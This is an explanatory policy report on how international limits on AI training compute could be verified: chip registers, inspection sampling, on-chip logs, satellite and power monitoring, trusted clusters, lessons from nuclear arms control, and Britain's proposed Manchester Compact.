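Most of the proposals limit training compute, because inspectors can count chips but can't measure how dangerous a model is. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, while nothing comparable exists for AI capabilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers capping models' scores on tests of AI research ability, but notes that testers can't currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

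*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

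*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking such rules into four parts, which the table explains in simpler terms.

| What a state would have to establish | Company records | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The other side has no hidden AI data centres | Foundries' output, server makers' deliveries | Satellites, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers |
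| Declared data centres run no secret jobs | Operators' job records, logs kept by the chips | Power meters and other sensors |
| Declared training runs happened as described | Developers' records of each run | Repeating parts of the run |
| Those runs obeyed the rules | The model, its data and its training compute | Tests of the model |

A state that wanted to cheat would do so wherever it was least likely to be caught. Excellent logs in every declared data centre would therefore do little to detect cheating if the state could easily build an undeclared one.

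Companies hold most of the evidence because few of them can make the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

### A register built from foundry and sales records

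A chip register records each advanced chip, its owner and its location. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes starting the register at the foundries, because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could then make chips on a 14-nanometre or finer process. Monitors would count what left each plant. Every company that handled the silicon afterwards would have to account for what it received, and if any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner, the register would link its serial number to that owner, who would have to report any later sale or loss.

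BIS already gets some of this information, for instance in foundries' quarterly reports. The register proposed in the Chip Security Act amendment would go further, but it would belong to the US Commerce Department, which China is unlikely to accept. Shavit suggests that a group of governments run such a register for everyone, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites on behalf of its members.

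Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate a chip register as highly feasible and estimate that states could set one up in less than a year. That seems plausible for new chips, but Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of the millions already sold. Owners would have to declare those chips, and the owners of smuggled chips would have the least reason to do so. Sellers' records would help, but they can list the wrong customer, as Lenovo's did after Alan Hao Hsu lied about his buyers.

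Under Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version of the scheme, countries would declare which data centres house AI chips and how many each contains. Inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of the chips was there, and could leave cameras to show whether any were removed later. Between visits, the time chips took to reply to a signal could confirm their rough location, but only if their keys stayed secret. A government laboratory might be able to extract a key from a chip even if a smuggler could not. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that it will take at least two more years to develop chips secure enough for a treaty.

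### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a country registers a million chips and has secretly moved 1% of them. Each chip that inspectors pick at random has a 99% chance of being where it should be. If they pick 300, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of chips missing but hardly at all on the size of the register, so 300 checks would work almost equally well for ten million chips. If the country had moved only 0.1% of its chips, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of finding a missing one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. In a register of a million chips, 0.1% is 1,000 chips. If these were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, they could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 29 days.

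Inspectors would also find innocent mistakes. If one entry in 200 were wrong because of a typing error or an unreported repair, a sample of 300 would contain one or two errors on average. A single missing chip would therefore justify further investigation but wouldn't prove cheating.

Shavit also considered a harder case, in which inspectors look for chips that are where they should be but took part in a banned training run. He assumed a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of about 10^25 operations spread over a month would need only about 1,300 of them. For a 90% chance of catching at least one, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

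The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the number of chips and falls as the permitted training run gets larger. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, Shavit's method would need about 2,300 inspectors for the same ten million chips. A strict treaty would therefore need several times as many inspectors as the IAEA has, or better technology.

No amount of sampling will find a chip that its owner never registered, because inspectors draw their sample from the register.

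### Balancing the books

To find unregistered chips, inspectors would have to compare the register with production. Suppose foundries and packagers report that they made 1,000,000 chips. Owners have declared 985,000, and inspectors have confirmed that 5,000 were scrapped:

1,000,000 − 985,000 − 5,000 = 10,000 chips unexplained.

If they were H100s, those 10,000 chips could do 10^25 operations in about a month. But a production figure that was 1% too high would also explain the whole gap. Inspectors should therefore start from the packagers' count, because a foundry's count of dies includes defective ones. They would also need to see scrapped chips destroyed, or an owner could write off working chips and keep them. Nuclear inspectors do similar sums with uranium and plutonium, but chips are easier to account for because they can be counted and have serial numbers, while nuclear material has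 to be weighed and analysed.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that show how many chips are still unaccounted for. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these owners, which would leave roughly a million chips unexplained. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house only about 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

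These figures come from public sources, and governments with access to sales records could make much more accurate estimates. Still, a million unexplained chips would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 each. If an agreement began tomorrow, that gap would remain for years, until the old chips wore out or became too slow to matter.

### Logs of what the chips did

A register doesn't show how chips have been used. Shavit proposes that each chip keep a log. At random moments, on average once every ten days, its firmware would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a hash, a short fingerprint of the copy. In 30 days, a chip would have a 95% chance (1 − e^−3) of recording at least one hash. An inspector who later found the hash could ask the owner which training run it came from. The owner would have to produce a record of the run, including its data, settings and intermediate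 versions of the model. Inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched the record. If they did, inspectors could tell from the record how large the run had been.

The last step is the weakest. Shavit acknowledges that researchers had already found ways to fool earlier versions of this test, and that a treaty would need a stronger one because a government might spend more on forging a record than it spent on the training. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and a log of that work would contain no model to check. Until someone finds a reliable way to distinguish such work from AI training, he would exempt some chips from logging.

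Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in today's AI chips could withstand a determined government. Replacing just four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion. They suggest instead attaching separate devices to existing chips, such as power meters or taps that copy a sample of the data passing between servers. Both sides could examine the design of a simple meter far more easily than the design of an Nvidia processor. But a meter gives only a rough estimate of how much computing a chip has done.

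Small metering errors can hide enough computing over several months to exceed the draft treaty's limit. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its declared jobs account for 6.9 million. At 40% of peak speed, the other 300,000 chip-hours amount to about 4 × 10^23 operations. That is under the limit, but three such months would exceed it. A 4% metering error could hide all of this use.

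Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that avoids much of this measurement. An operator could wire chips closely together in groups of, say, 128 and give each group only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, which requires sending little data over that connection, but they couldn't efficiently join thousands of others in a training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables and watch the building, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

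### Evidence from outside the companies

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations. A state could use five of them without the other side's permission: satellite and aircraft surveillance, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three others are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and the last two depend on features built into the chips. The paper gives at least one way to evade each method, such as putting a data centre underground and releasing its heat into a lake.

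Satellites are good at finding large data centres. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it. Only four sites in the test were below 10 megawatts, so the exact cut-off is uncertain. Smaller sites are harder to spot because the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

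A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out in electricity records, but it doesn't necessarily come from an AI data center, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone.

The draft treaty would ban unmonitored clusters even if they were more than 600 times smaller than those that satellites can reliably find. A training limit of 10^26 operations would be much easier to police, because 10,000 H100s would need most of a year to reach it. But Anthropic says it trained some of its strongest models with less than that. States would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved, and each reduction would make violations easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail first.

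People who work on AI projects may notice violations that satellites can't detect. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Any of them could report a violation, at least in a country where it is safe to do so. A government could reduce the risk of being reported by using a small, closely watched team, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly and in person, so that an employer can't easily prevent someone from speaking.

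### When a company and its government are on the same side

Under export controls, a regulator polices sellers who may prefer not to know where their chips go. Under a treaty, the government itself might want to cheat and order its companies to help. Records from a state-controlled cloud provider would then be very weak evidence that the state's declaration was true, even if they matched it.

Shavit considers a government that makes several firms each contribute a few chips to a banned training run. An inspector who audited one firm would probably miss it. He suggests treating all the firms as one owner when choosing which chips to inspect, but the sample would have to be much larger, so this is practical only for the biggest runs. A government could also pressure a chip designer to hide a way to switch off the logging in its firmware. Chinese inspectors would have reason to worry about this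 with Nvidia's chips, and American inspectors with Huawei's.

Records from different countries would be harder to falsify together. An H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If TSMC and Nvidia left 10,000 H200s out of their records, the memory makers' records would still show 60,000 stacks with no matching chips. This check would be much weaker if companies under one government made every part of a chip, which China hopes to achieve.

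Inspectors who find a violation also have to work out who is to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that reported a rogue company would look innocent, while one that failed to report a violation it should have noticed might be complicit.

### Keeping trade secrets from the inspectors

A developer will not want a foreign inspector to see its training data or model weights. Even if inspectors were honest, their computers might not be secure. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, identifies protecting sensitive information as one of several problems that AI treaties would probably share with nuclear ones.

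Baker and colleagues distinguish between records of chip ownership and records of chip use. Telling a rival that a data centre in Arizona has 50,000 chips reveals little of commercial value. It might help an enemy choose targets in a war, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Records of use are far more sensitive, since they can include the model itself.

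Several proposals for checking training records rely on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection. The developer would first give the inspectors only hashes of its records, which would make later changes detectable without revealing the contents. It would then load the real records into the cluster, which would confirm that they matched the hashes, repeat parts of the training and report whether the run had passed these checks. The inspectors would learn the result and almost nothing else. Someone would still have to build the cluster, and each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

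Arms-control inspectors use simpler precautions. The host country's representatives accompany nuclear inspectors at all times. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed 18 inspections a year for narrow tasks such as counting the warheads on a missile. The IAEA puts numbered seals on nuclear material so that inspectors can check whether anyone has moved it and don't have to watch the operator all day. Wasil and colleagues propose similarly limited access to data centres, which would give inspectors enough information to rule out a banned training run but not enough to learn what the chips are working on. Shavit would let owners remove the storage from a server and send it to a neutral site, which would keep inspectors out of the data centre.

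The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the closest comparison to commercial AI, because it inspects private chemical plants. It sorts chemicals into three groups by how dangerous they are and inspects plants accordingly. A treaty on AI could similarly put most of its inspectors in the largest data centres. Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A right to inspect may deter some cheating even if nobody uses it, though governments evidently find it awkward to accuse one another.

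These comparisons have limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot enforce the rules itself. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI inspectorate could likewise lose access when suspicion is greatest.

### Intelligence that a government can't show

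National intelligence agencies may be the first to find a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies rather than through its own work. But publishing an agency's evidence could expose the source, which is also why BIS sometimes withholds suspects' names from sellers. If a government kept its evidence secret, other countries could not check it, and a rival could dismiss the charge as propaganda.

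Inspectors can still use intelligence to decide where to look. If an agency suspected a warehouse, its government could request a visit, and any country could assess the evidence inspectors found there. The request might reveal that someone had leaked information. Mixing such visits with random ones would help conceal the reason for them, but many trips would be wasted.

Small countries have few spies of their own. Baker and colleagues argue that these countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, because each would have a strong interest in exposing the other's violations. This would give small countries little protection if both powers cheated or preferred to overlook a violation for the sake of a trade deal.

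### What has been tested

Researchers have tested parts of these schemes. They have timed replies from H100 chips and used satellite images to find data centres. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, in which security features in the chips let testers evaluate a model confidentially. These tests all relied on willing participants or public information, and none involved a government that was trying to cheat.

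Nobody has yet run an international chip register, and no two rival states have built a trusted cluster together. Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to evade the technical methods until much more research is done, while interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the methods they describe need years of work, but argue that governments could make up for much of this by letting inspectors into data centres. They assume worldwide political will comparable to America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the will to adopt their treaty.

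### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British government has come closer than most to proposing an international agreement on AI. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker one, and presented the country as an impartial mediator, according to a Politico report cited in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact".

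The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". The announcement does not mention chip registers or limits on training compute, so Britain has not endorsed the kind of treaty these researchers propose.

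The third guardrail comes closest to verification, but it concerns experts who check developers, much as METR does at Anthropic. The announcement doesn't explain how one state would check another. AISI promised to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. It has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the standards only described good practice, companies could follow them without any government learning where the chips were.

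Britain intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This may weaken its case abroad, since it would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that British law does not yet require.

The G20 would be a useful place to start on a chip register. Its members include the United States, China and South Korea, and the European Union represents the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a member, and China would object to treating it as a state. The IAEA has worked around the same problem and has long inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan, which is not an IAEA member.
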